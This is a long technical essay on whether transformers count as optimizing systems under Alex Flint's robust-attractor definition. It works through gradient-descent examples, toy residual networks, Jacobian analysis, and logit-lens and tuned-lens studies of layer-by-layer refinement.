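# Is a Transformer an Optimizing System? The Robust-Attractor Definition Applied to Forward Passes, Sampling and Training

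## What does the robust-attractor definition of optimization say?

In computer science, optimization means finding the input at which some function takes its smallest or largest value. Engineers use the word more loosely, for making a factory or a bridge better suited to its purpose. Much of the argument about AI risk rests on the concept, because a machine that keeps pushing the world towards some outcome even when people get in its way poses a different problem from one that only computes an answer. Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are transformers, which are neural networks that pass their input through a long stack of similar layers. It is not obvious whether this process is optimization or plain calculation, and the answer depends a good deal on the definition.

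*The ground of optimization*, an essay Alex Flint posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2020, gives a definition precise enough to test. Flint asked what a program that minimises a function has in common with a team of people building a house, and concluded that both are optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of states from anywhere within a larger set, and it keeps evolving towards the same small set if something disturbs it on the way.

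Flint illustrates the definition with a building crew in a sealed chamber that contains food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint for a house. The *configuration space* is the set of all possible states of the system, here every arrangement of the people and materials. The *target set* is the few arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint stands in the chamber. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to the target set, here any arrangement with a viable crew and usable materials. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system while the process is running. If an intruder knocks out some walls at night, the crew replaces them the next day and still finishes the house. If the intruder scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no crew remains to build anything. Every basin has such an edge, which Flint calls its rim.

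The target set must also be smaller than the basin. Flint uses this condition to exclude bottle caps. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, had pointed out that some definitions of optimization would include them, since a cap keeps water molecules within a small region. The molecules start inside the bottle and stay there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in, so the basin and the target are the same set.

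Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems. The crew, tools and bricks in the chamber all belong to the system, and he asks whether they jointly move towards the target, without singling out one part as an optimizer that acts on the rest. He also treats a computer running an optimization program as a physical machine rather than a changing number. Since any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, he suggests either assuming an outside power supply or judging the system only up to some finite time.

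Flint acknowledges that his definition is close to existing mathematics. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a rule that depends on the state itself, and he equates an optimizing system with a dynamical system that has one or more *attractors*, sets of states that nearby states move towards. For a rule that a program applies repeatedly, the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define the basin of a set A as all starting points from which the successive states eventually enter and stay within any neighbourhood of A, however narrow. Under this definition, a disturbed state that is still in the basin is just another starting point, which is why a reviewer of Flint's essay called its clause about perturbations redundant.

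Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that mathematicians had not agreed on the most useful definition of "attractor". Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Attractor*, requires that an attractor not divide into several attractors with basins of their own, whereas Flint's target set may contain several. For example, a ball in a valley with two hollows has two attractors in Weisstein's sense, but Flint can count both hollows as one target set. A push that sends the ball from one hollow to the other then does not take it out of the basin.

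### Computing the square root of two

Flint's main example is a short program that finds √2 by minimising the function (x² − 2)². The program uses gradient descent: it computes the slope of the function at the current estimate, moves the estimate a little way downhill, and repeats. The slope is 4x(x² − 2). Flint multiplies it by a step size of 0.001, but a step size of 0.05 makes the run short enough to follow by hand. Each update is then

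new x = x − 0.05 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.4 − 0.2x²)

Starting from x = 1, the estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413 and 1.414. Near √2 (about 1.41421), each step reduces the error to roughly a fifth, because the derivative of the update rule, 1.4 − 0.6x², equals 0.2 at √2.

Suppose someone pauses the program after the third step, when the variable holds 1.393, and overwrites it with 0.5. The program continues from the new value through 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273, 1.370 and 1.404, and arrives at √2 a few steps late. Overwriting the variable with 2 delays the program less. The next update gives exactly 1.2, and the run then repeats steps it has already taken. Flint points out that this kind of recovery is unusual for computer code. Overwriting a variable at random while a web server is handling a request usually causes a crash or a wrong answer.

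Flint describes the starting configurations as those in which the variable holds any floating-point number, that is, any number the computer can store in its usual format for decimals. But the system does not recover from every such number, as a few more values show.

| Value written into the variable | Next three estimates | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675, 0.883, 1.099 | √2 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
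| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, −53,751 | nowhere: the estimates grow without limit |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the variable is set to 3, the slope is so steep that the next step overshoots zero and lands at −1.2. The run then mirrors the original one and settles at −√2, which minimises the function equally well but is the wrong answer. This happens because the factor 1.4 − 0.2x² turns negative once x exceeds √7, about 2.65, so the part of the basin around √2 stretches from 0 to √7. Values a little above √7 mostly end at −√2, and beyond √12, about 3.46, every step takes the estimate further from zero than the last. Flint's smaller step size moves the √7 boundary out to about 15.9 but doesn't remove it. A run that starts at 0 stops at once whatever the step size, because the slope there is zero. A run that starts at −1 ends at −√2 with any small step size.

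This slip in the example does not undermine the definition, since Flint insists that every basin is finite. It does show, though, how much the basin depends on the choice of target. Writing 3 into the variable leaves the system within its basin if the target set contains both roots, but takes it outside if the set contains only √2.

### Systems that return and systems that do not

Most physical systems fail the test. Flint's first case is a billiard table with the balls in motion. Left alone, they come to rest in some arrangement, but if a hand reaches in and moves one ball a few inches, they come to rest in a different one. No particular arrangement draws them back. (The verdict assumes that the target is an arrangement of the balls and not stillness as such, which they reach either way.)

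Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system either. A small push moves it into a slightly different orbit, where it stays, whereas a small push on the billiard table leads to chaotic motion. Later in the same essay, when he translates his terms into those of dynamical systems theory, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a repeating loop of states that all belong to the target set. This contradicts his earlier statement, which is the correct one.

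A limit cycle must repeat, but a lecture on differential equations from MIT OpenCourseWare adds two conditions: no other closed path may lie arbitrarily close to the cycle, and neighbouring paths must spiral in towards it. The lecturer's example of a system that fails is x′ = y, y′ = −x, where the prime means rate of change. Its solutions are circles around the origin. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the radius stays constant, and a state pushed from a circle of radius 1 to one of radius 1.1 stays on the larger circle. The lecturer contrasts this with breathing. People can breathe faster on purpose, but once they stop paying attention, hormones and carbon dioxide in the blood bring the old rhythm back.

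A satellite without air drag resembles the circles. Its energy is constant, and it could follow any neighbouring orbit equally well. *Limit cycles and separatrix cycles*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo, describes how such energy-conserving systems can have families of closely spaced periodic solutions, while a periodic solution with no close neighbours may attract the states around it. Weisstein states that conservative systems in general have no attractors. A process can therefore repeat perfectly without correcting errors, and so without being an optimizing system.

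A tree can correct for large disturbances. Flint considers a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on a side, containing soil, air and one tree. From a seed or a sapling, the system develops towards a state in which the tree is fully grown. If someone moves the soil, strips leaves or saws off a branch, the tree resumes growing, and Flint adds that a tree cut at the base of the trunk can grow a new one. The branches end up in different places each time, so the target set contains many configurations. That set is still tiny compared with all the ways the same atoms could fill the cube, most of which are a thin haze of gas.

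### Three measures of an optimizing system

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and proposes three ways to compare systems. One is *robustness*, which is the number of dimensions along which someone can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A ball rolling down a valley recovers from a shove but not from a wall across its path. A ball accompanied by a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom can recover from both.

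*Duality* is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot and the vase it is moving divide cleanly into these parts, and such a system often keeps working after a large change to the vase but fails after a tiny change to the robot's memory. A tree does not divide at all. Even its DNA is not a separate optimizing part, because it is in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery.

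*Retargetability* is how easily a very small change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an equally robust optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot move the vase to a different room, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

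The square-root program is robust along one dimension, the variable that holds the estimate, and fragile along almost all others, since a random edit to its code will probably break it. It is highly dualistic because the code is separate from the estimate. It is also easy to retarget. Changing the 2 in the formula to a 3 makes the program settle at √3, at the same speed and from a slightly wider range of starting values.

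Flint set his definition against an older one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from an agent's ranking of possible outcomes and asks what share of them rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The smaller the share, the more optimization, measured in bits as the base-two logarithm of one over the share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline for how likely outcomes are when nobody optimizes, while Flint's definition needs neither. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of thirty coin flips. Any sequence scores 30 bits against a ranking that happens to put it first, and he asks how one would know that no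 mind had wanted it. Flint's test is to turn over a coin and see whether anything turns it back. Yudkowsky also remarks that talk of optimization is useful when people can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow outcome. This is close to Flint's definition, except that Flint defines optimization by the system's physical behaviour rather than by what an observer can predict.

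### The parts of a transformer

Applying the definition to a language model requires knowing what changes inside the model and when. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. A transformer usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In the original 2017 transformer, each vector had 512 entries.

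Every layer has two main parts. The first, *attention*, moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for "it" is more useful once it contains information about the chicken. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query of "it" with the keys of only "it" and earlier tokens, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query vector. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the value vectors using these weights. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

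The second part, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer), handles each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total for a token is its *residual stream*. *Topological Steering* (2026) writes out the common form of this, in which a layer adds the attention output first and the MLP output second, after rescaling the input to each. For most purposes the two additions fit into one line:

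x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

Here x(l) stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens as they enter layer l, and f_l for everything that layer l adds to them. The formula resembles the update in the square-root program, which also adds a correction to a current value. But the square-root program applies the same rule at every step, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights and therefore its own f_l. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the additions as refining the information in the stream from layer to layer. The formula alone does not guarantee refinement, because a running total can drift or grow instead of settling.

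A *forward pass* is one trip of the text through all the layers. At the end, the model rescales the last token's vector and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. During the pass the weights stay fixed and only the vectors change. The computation runs once from input to output, as in the feed-forward face-recognition network that Flint mentions in passing as an AI system but not an optimizing one.

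A forward pass produces probabilities for the next token, and a separate program uses them to produce text. *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains that the next token is usually either drawn at random according to the probabilities or chosen as the most probable one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence, in a cycle called the *sampling loop*. When a model works as an agent, the text it receives on the next round can also include a message from a person or the output of a program, so the loop runs partly through the outside world. The state that changes between rounds is the text, together with any effects the text has had.

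The weights themselves come from training. Before it begins they are mostly random numbers. The training program takes passages of existing text, has the network assign probabilities to each next token, and computes a loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Gradient descent then changes all the weights at once:

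new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Training programs usually estimate the slope from a small batch of text at a time and adjust the steps in various ways, but the basic procedure is the same one that finds √2, with billions of variables instead of one.

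## What must be specified before a transformer can be tested against it?

Flint's essay seems to answer the question in passing. He treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and optimizing systems as a subset of AI systems. In this he follows the researcher Eric Drexler, who had pointed out that most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. Flint classes the feed-forward face-recognition network as an AI system that does not optimize, and a transformer's forward pass is also feed-forward.

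Flint gives no reasons for the example, so we can only infer them. He probably expected the network to be as fragile as most computer code is when someone overwrites a variable. If someone changes the numbers halfway through a face-recognition network, the remaining layers work from the new numbers and may name the wrong person. He may also have thought that such a network has no single target, since photographs of a thousand people should lead to a thousand different names. And unlike the square-root program, a network that runs once from input to output does not loop to improve an estimate.

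These reasons are weaker for a transformer than they look. Whether later layers undo a change has to be measured. The variety of names is not a problem if we test one photograph, or one prompt, at a time. And each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, so it could in principle correct what earlier layers added. Flint's remark is a reasonable guess about feed-forward networks, but he did not test it.

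### Five choices

To apply the definition, one must choose the state, the time step, what stays constant, which perturbations count, and the target set. A reader of Flint's essay used the satellite example to show how much depends on these choices. Thin air slows a real satellite until it comes down. If the target set is wreckage on the ground and the air is part of the system, the satellite belongs to an optimizing system, and thrusters that push it back up are a perturbation. If the target set is the original orbit and the thrusters are part of the system, the air is the perturbation. The satellite can follow the same path under both descriptions.

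The same freedom exists for a transformer. Suppose an experimenter alters the last token's vector halfway through the layers. Later attention heads may restore some of the lost information by copying it from the intact vectors of earlier tokens. If the experimenter scrambles every token's vector, there is no clean copy to draw on. The same network could therefore pass when the state is one token's vector and the others count as surroundings, but fail when the state includes them all. The time step also matters, because if one step is a whole forward pass, there is no intermediate state to disturb.

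The following table makes the five choices for the forward pass, the sampling loop and the training process.

| | Forward pass | Sampling loop | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The residual-stream vectors of all tokens, and the number of the current layer | The text so far and, for an agent, the files and other things that its actions can change | All the weights, and any running averages that the training program keeps |
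| Time step | One layer | One token or, for an agent, one round of output and response | One update of the weights |
| Held constant | The weights and the prompt | The weights, the task and the rule for choosing tokens | The network's design, the source of training text and the loss function |
| Perturbations | Changing the vectors between two layers | Replacing, deleting or inserting text, or changing a file | Changing some of the weights between two updates |
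| Target set | Final vectors that give the right next-token probabilities for this prompt, within a stated margin | Texts or situations with a stated property, such as a program that passes its tests | Weights whose loss is below a stated value |

Flint would prefer a larger state, the whole physical computer, to avoid mistaking an inert part for the complete system. But his square-root program is robust only in the variable that holds the estimate, and restricting disturbances to the residual stream is similar. The layers still belong to the system because they determine how the state changes. Damaging the weights is like editing the square-root program's code, and a system can be fragile to such changes and still be an optimizing system.

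A test must also specify whether randomness is part of the system or a perturbation. In the table, the random draw of tokens and the random choice of training batches count as part of the systems' normal operation. If they counted as perturbations instead, both systems would be constantly perturbed, and reaching the same target would show more robustness.

### Why Flint does not look for an optimizer

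Each column of the table describes a whole system and does not single out any part as "the optimizer". Flint defends this approach with an example from Filan, the researcher who had raised the bottle cap problem. Filan was criticising definitions on which a thing optimizes for a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing did not exist or acted randomly. A person without a working liver could not earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the person's bank balance. On these definitions, the liver is therefore optimizing for the bank balance. Filan found this absurd, because the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

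Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, whose target set is the states in which the bank balance is high. The liver is necessary to this system, as a fuel pump is necessary to a moving car. But asking whether the pump does the moving assumes that some part must, and Flint rejects that assumption. Filan answers that a liver clearly optimizes the bodily functions it keeps steady, and that he had denied only that it optimizes income.

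The two still disagree about method. Filan wants a definition that people could apply by reading a program's code, because one reason for having a definition is to avoid running dangerous optimizers. Flint's definition concerns what the system does when it runs and when someone interferes with it.

Filan later noticed that the definitions he had criticised also fail in the opposite direction. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In it, a person chooses to act, but a hidden device would have forced the same act if they had chosen otherwise. Similarly, if a room has a spare heater that starts whenever the main heater fails, removing the main heater leaves the temperature unchanged, even though the main heater was keeping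 the room warm.

Researchers often study neural networks by deleting a part and measuring how much worse the output becomes. Filan's examples show the limits of using this method to study optimization. A large drop in output quality may only mean that the part is necessary, like the liver, and no drop may mean that another part took over. Flint's test instead leaves the parts in place and disturbs the state they work on.

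A reader of the essay proposed a definition that can be used to credit a model with its contribution. Under this definition, an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for the task's target. The reader recognized that this is too broad, because accounting software would qualify: adding it to an office with an accountant produces a system that tends towards correct accounts. The proposed fix was to require that the system keep working when the human's behaviour changes too.

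### Two networks that follow the same path

A small example shows why disturbing the state is necessary at all. Take two networks of 32 layers, and let the state of each be a single number x. Both should finish close to a number c, which stands for the right answer to the prompt. Every layer of Network A closes a fifth of the remaining gap:

new x = x + 0.2(c − x)

This is gradient descent on the function ½(x − c)² with a step size of 0.2. Network B adds fixed amounts regardless of x: 0.2c in its first layer, 0.16c in its second, 0.128c in its third and so on, with each amount a fifth smaller than the last.

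If c is 1 and x starts at 0, both networks pass through 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, and both reach 0.9992 after the last layer. An observer who watched only runs like this one could not tell the networks apart, but they behave differently when someone adds 0.5 to x after the second layer.

| After layer | Undisturbed (A and B) | A, disturbed | B, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
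| 3 | 0.488 | 0.888 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.910 | 1.090 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.963 | 1.332 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 1.472 |
| 32 | 0.9992 | 0.9998 | 1.4992 |

Network A calculates each addition from the current x, so it adds less when x is already high. The disturbance shrinks by a fifth in each of the 30 remaining layers, and A ends only 0.5 × 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0006, from where it would have ended without the disturbance. B ends 0.5 away because its additions do not depend on x. A recovers much less if the disturbance comes after layer 30, because only two layers remain, and it ends 0.32 away.

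Both networks refine their answer, in the sense that each layer of an undisturbed run brings x closer to c, but only A has an attractor. Evidence that successive layers of a transformer approach the final answer therefore does not show that they would return to it after a disturbance. Attraction could also occur without refinement, if layers pulled x strongly towards a sequence of values that wanders before it reaches c.

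The same difference shows in the sizes of the basin and the target. If the target is a range of final values 0.01 wide, the states after layer 2 that lead into it in Network B also form a range 0.01 wide, because the remaining layers only shift the range. In Network A, they form a range about 8 wide, some 800 times as large. B fails for much the same reason as Flint's bottle cap, since its basin is no larger than its target.

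So far c has stayed outside the state. In a standard transformer, the prompt enters only at the first layer, so whatever serves as c must be carried in the residual stream with everything else. Suppose the state of Network A is the pair (x, c), and each layer passes c on unchanged. The network is still robust to changes in x, because disturbances to x die out. But a change to c retargets it: adding 0.5 to c after layer 2 makes x follow the new c and end 0.4994 above its old final value. The attractor is the whole line of states in which x equals c, and states move towards the line but not along it.

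### From one number to thousands

A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of entries for each token, and a disturbance can shrink in some directions and grow in others. The tool for keeping track of this is the *Jacobian*, a matrix that lists how much each output of a function changes for a small change in each input. Let J_l be the Jacobian of f_l, the part that layer l adds to the stream, at the point that an undisturbed run passes through. If someone adds a small vector δ to the stream just before layer k, the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs after the last layer L is approximately

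(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_(k+1)) (I + J_k) δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It appears because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it. The largest *singular value* of this product of matrices is the greatest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. If that value is far below 1, the product makes every vector much shorter, so the network recovers from every small disturbance at layer k. If it is above 1, at least one kind of error grows.

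In Network A, with c held fixed, every J_l is −0.2, so every factor is 0.8. In Network B, every J_l is 0, so every factor is 1. Because of the identity matrix, an error in a transformer persists unless later layers produce something that depends on it and cancels it. Small effects also compound across layers. If J_l were 0.05 in every layer, an error of 0.5 after layer 2 of 32 would grow to about 2.2.

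The layers have to be judged together. If each layer is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, then the whole stack is one too. But a stack of layers with different weights can amplify errors even if each layer, applied repeatedly by itself, would eventually shrink them. Take one matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and another with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Applying either one repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector toward zero, but alternating them multiplies some vectors by about 4.5 with each pair of steps.

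The product is accurate only for small disturbances. For larger ones, an experimenter has to run the network with and without the disturbance and compare the results. A careful experiment reports the error both on a fixed scale and as a percentage of the state x. In Network B, the disturbance of 0.5 is 139% of x after layer 2 and 50% at the end because x has grown. Someone who looked only at percentages would report that B had recovered substantially, although no layer corrected anything. The percentage still matters because a transformer rescales its final vector before computing the next-token scores, so an error that is small relative to the vector has less influence on them.

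### One prompt at a time

A standard transformer does not fit the textbook picture of an attractor, because its depth is finite and its layers differ. One layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may move it, so the layers need not share a resting point. Attractors also describe behavior as the number of steps grows without limit, whereas even a deep transformer has only about a hundred. Flint's suggestion of judging a system up to a finite time resolves most of these problems. *Defining optimization*, a web page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of agents), similarly suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path. The target then concerns only the state after the last layer, and any statement about recovery has to include how many layers remained. For Network A, the error was 0.0006 or 0.32 depending on that number.

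The basin must also be defined separately for each prompt. A useful model gives different answers to "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", so its forward pass cannot take every starting state to the same small target. For a given prompt, the basin consists of altered versions of the residual stream that still lead to the right answer. It cannot contain every possible stream. The prompt enters only at the first layer, so replacing all the vectors at a later layer with those from the Japan prompt would leave the remaining layers with no information that the question was about France.

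The choice of target matters even more. The easiest target to use in an experiment is whatever the network would have produced without the disturbance, because the experimenter does not need to know the right answer. But any process can be described as aiming at exactly what it ends up doing, which *Defining optimization* lists among its hard cases. A network can still fail a test that uses this target, as Network B does, but the test measures error correction. Some computer memory stores extra bits so that it can repair a bit that flips by accident, and it restores the original data whether or not that data was right.

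An experimenter has to state the target independently of the run. Suppose a model wrongly completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". If it returns to "Lyon" after a disturbance, it has corrected its deviation from the undisturbed run. But if the target is "Paris", the undisturbed run already missed it, and returning to "Lyon" counts as a failure.

A target defined by words adds another complication, because many different final vectors produce the same most probable token. Suppose Network B outputs "yes" whenever its final x is above 0.5. If someone subtracts 0.4 after layer 2, x ends at 0.599 and the output is still "yes", even though the full error of 0.4 remains. An experiment that records only the chosen token would mistake the unchanged output for recovery. Comparing the final vectors, or the probabilities of all the tokens, avoids this mistake.

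### Objections to the form of the definition

One reader of Flint's essay observed that the definition depends heavily on the choice of configuration space. Anyone can add variables to a system, along with a rule that sets them all to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size, so any system can appear to be a powerful optimizer. A less artificial example is a program that only sets one variable to zero. It would seem to optimize more strongly if the variable had room for more digits.

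Each layer of a transformer computes queries, keys, values and other temporary numbers, many of which can be discarded once the layer has finished. If the state included those discarded numbers, the system would "recover" perfectly from any change to them. Restricting the state to the residual stream excludes them. Even then, the final rescaling gives almost every vector a standard length, so a test that measured only length would find a perfect attractor in nearly every model. *Defining optimization* accepts that such boring attractors count as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. For the forward pass, the sensible safeguard is to choose disturbances that would change the answer if nothing corrected them.

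The word "small" in the definition also caused problems. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, a post by the LessWrong user DragonGod, points out that comparing sizes makes little sense when the configuration space is infinite. A square-root algorithm may start from any positive number and end somewhere in a narrow interval around the root. The interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, yet the algorithm has clearly done some optimizing. Another reader asked whether a target set with one state fewer than the full space would still qualify.

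Comparing widths, as with Networks A and B, gives a graded answer to both. A basin 800 times as wide as its target indicates strong optimization, and one that is barely wider indicates hardly any. In more dimensions, volume replaces width, but stretching the space unevenly can change the ratio of volumes. Measuring sets by their probability instead would make the target of a strong optimizing system count as large, because the system makes its target very probable. Using the probability that each state would have if the process had not acted avoids this problem, but it brings back the baseline that Yudkowsky's measure needed and Flint hoped to avoid.

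The researcher John Wentworth objected that Flint's definition requires a process in time, but some programs solve optimization problems without one. To minimise (x − c)², a program can set the derivative, 2(x − c), to zero and solve algebraically to get x = c. It never improves on a first guess, so there is no estimate to disturb. Another reader replied that the computer running the program still passes through a series of physical states. The response was that the computer's initial states may have nothing in common with the target states, whereas Flint's definition requires the target states to be a small part of a larger basin.

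The objection is serious for transformers because a layer might compute the solution to a problem directly. The network would then optimize in the computer scientist's sense but fail Flint's test. A negative result therefore shows only that the network does not correct disturbances during the computation, not whether it solves optimization problems. Wentworth added that many methods use iterative optimization only for a subproblem. For instance, a program that applies the quadratic formula may find the square root by repeated improvement and then finish with ordinary arithmetic. It would recover from a disturbance to the square root during the iteration, but not from one during the later arithmetic. A transformer could likewise have an attractor for some intermediate quantity without having one for its answer.

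Vanessa Kosoy called the clause about perturbations redundant in a review for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, in which forum members reassessed that year's posts. (Kosoy also thought the definition incomplete as an account of AI risk because it leaves out learning.) The argument that a disturbed state is just another starting point is correct for the square-root program, which applies the same rule at every step, but it needs a qualification for a stack of different layers.

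Suppose the first layer of Network C replaces any x with c, and the other 31 layers do nothing. Every starting value leads to c, so the basin of starting values is the entire number line and the target is a single point. By that standard, C is a better optimizing system than A. But if someone adds 0.5 after layer 2, the error stays until the end. C would have corrected the same value at the start, but the only layer that could do so has already run.

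Kosoy's argument holds if the layer number is part of the state, as in the table above, and the basin includes states from the middle of a run. A value of 1.5 before layer 1 and a value of 1.5 before layer 3 are then different states, and in Network C only the one before layer 1 leads to c. Flint's physical view of computation has the same effect, because a computer's memory includes a record of how far the program has run. Without these conditions, the clause about perturbations adds a requirement for a transformer, and an experimenter has to disturb the residual stream at several depths as well as vary the starting state.

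## Do the layers of a standard transformer refine one answer step by step?

Networks A and B both bring x closer to c in every layer, so we cannot tell them apart by recording an ordinary run. A recording can still show whether the layers of a real transformer approach their answer gradually. The idea that layers might do this came from image recognition. Residual networks for images add the output of each block of layers to a running total, as transformers do, and some researchers suspected that the blocks keep improving one description of the image instead of each building a new one.

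Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, put this suspicion into a formula. Write loss(x) for the loss that would result if the network's final classifier read the state x directly. If a block adds a small amount f(x), then

loss(x + f(x)) ≈ loss(x) + f(x) · ∇loss(x)

where ∇loss(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying the formula to one block after another makes the final loss roughly equal to the loss at the first block plus one dot product for each block. Training can lower the final loss by making these dot products negative, so that every block pushes the state somewhat downhill. This is the *iterative-refinement hypothesis*. On this view the blocks act like steps of gradient descent on the state, although no block computes a slope. The approximation fails for blocks that add a lot.

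Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the hypothesis on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They measured the cosine of the angle between each block's output and the gradient of the loss. The cosine is −1 if the block moves the state in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and 0 if it moves the state at right angles to the gradient. It was negative for all blocks, most strongly for the later ones. In two of the four network designs, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its length, and the later blocks changed it far less. They concluded that early blocks mostly build new representations and later ones refine them. Much of the late improvement came from borderline images, which the next block often moved to the correct side of the boundary. On test images, however, the loss rose again after the last block.

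Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, using about 16 million tokens of text. In every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but only one in twenty pairs of random vectors with the same number of entries has a cosine below −0.0006. The updates therefore do tend to point downhill, but only slightly. Even at a cosine of −0.05, the angle is about 93 degrees and the part of the update along the gradient makes up only a quarter of one percent of its squared length, so most of what a layer adds to the stream does not directly lower the loss.

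### Decoding a prediction from each layer

A more direct method is to read a prediction out of the residual stream before the model has finished. In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, which takes the vector after some layer and treats it as if the remaining layers had added nothing:

logit lens(x) = rescale(x) · W

Here "rescale" is the model's final rescaling and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one score for each vocabulary entry. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the decoded probabilities approached the final ones fairly steadily from layer to layer. This made the refinement idea easy to picture, because one could watch a guess about the next token improve.

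The logit lens worked less well on later models. In one passage that Belrose and colleagues gave to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess was often the token the model had just read. The logit lens also systematically favours some words. The researchers measured this bias by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution over the vocabulary was 4 to 5 bits away from that of the final layer. The same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

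One cause is that different layers can hold the same information in different forms. The matrix W fits the form used at the end, so it misreads earlier ones. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer l:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(A_l x + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained each A and b to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the decoded predictions tended to converge smoothly, and each further layer predicted the text better on average. How soon they converged depended on the text. On the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Pythia 12B's decoded predictions became very confident in early layers after "It was the best of times", probably because the model had memorised some of the passage.

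The smooth curves need some caution because a tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's final output. An accurate prediction at layer 10 shows that a simple transformation can extract the answer from the residual stream there. Later layers may use that information differently or compute the answer again in another way.

### Which layers refine the prediction

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that language models work in four overlapping stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a million tokens of varied text. The table gives the evidence from ordinary runs and from the weights.

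| Stage | Position | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join pieces of words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and attention outputs are large compared with MLP outputs |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build descriptions of meaning and context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn those descriptions into candidate next tokens | The KL divergence from the final prediction falls quickly |
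| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | MLP outputs are at their largest |

The researchers linked the later stages to two kinds of neuron in the MLPs. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network, become most common about 85% of the way through, and then give way to suppression neurons. Several neurons contribute to a prediction. When Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing", those that read several neurons did better than any that read one. In some Pythia models the decoded prediction became less confident in the last layers, so these layers don't always sharpen the prediction.

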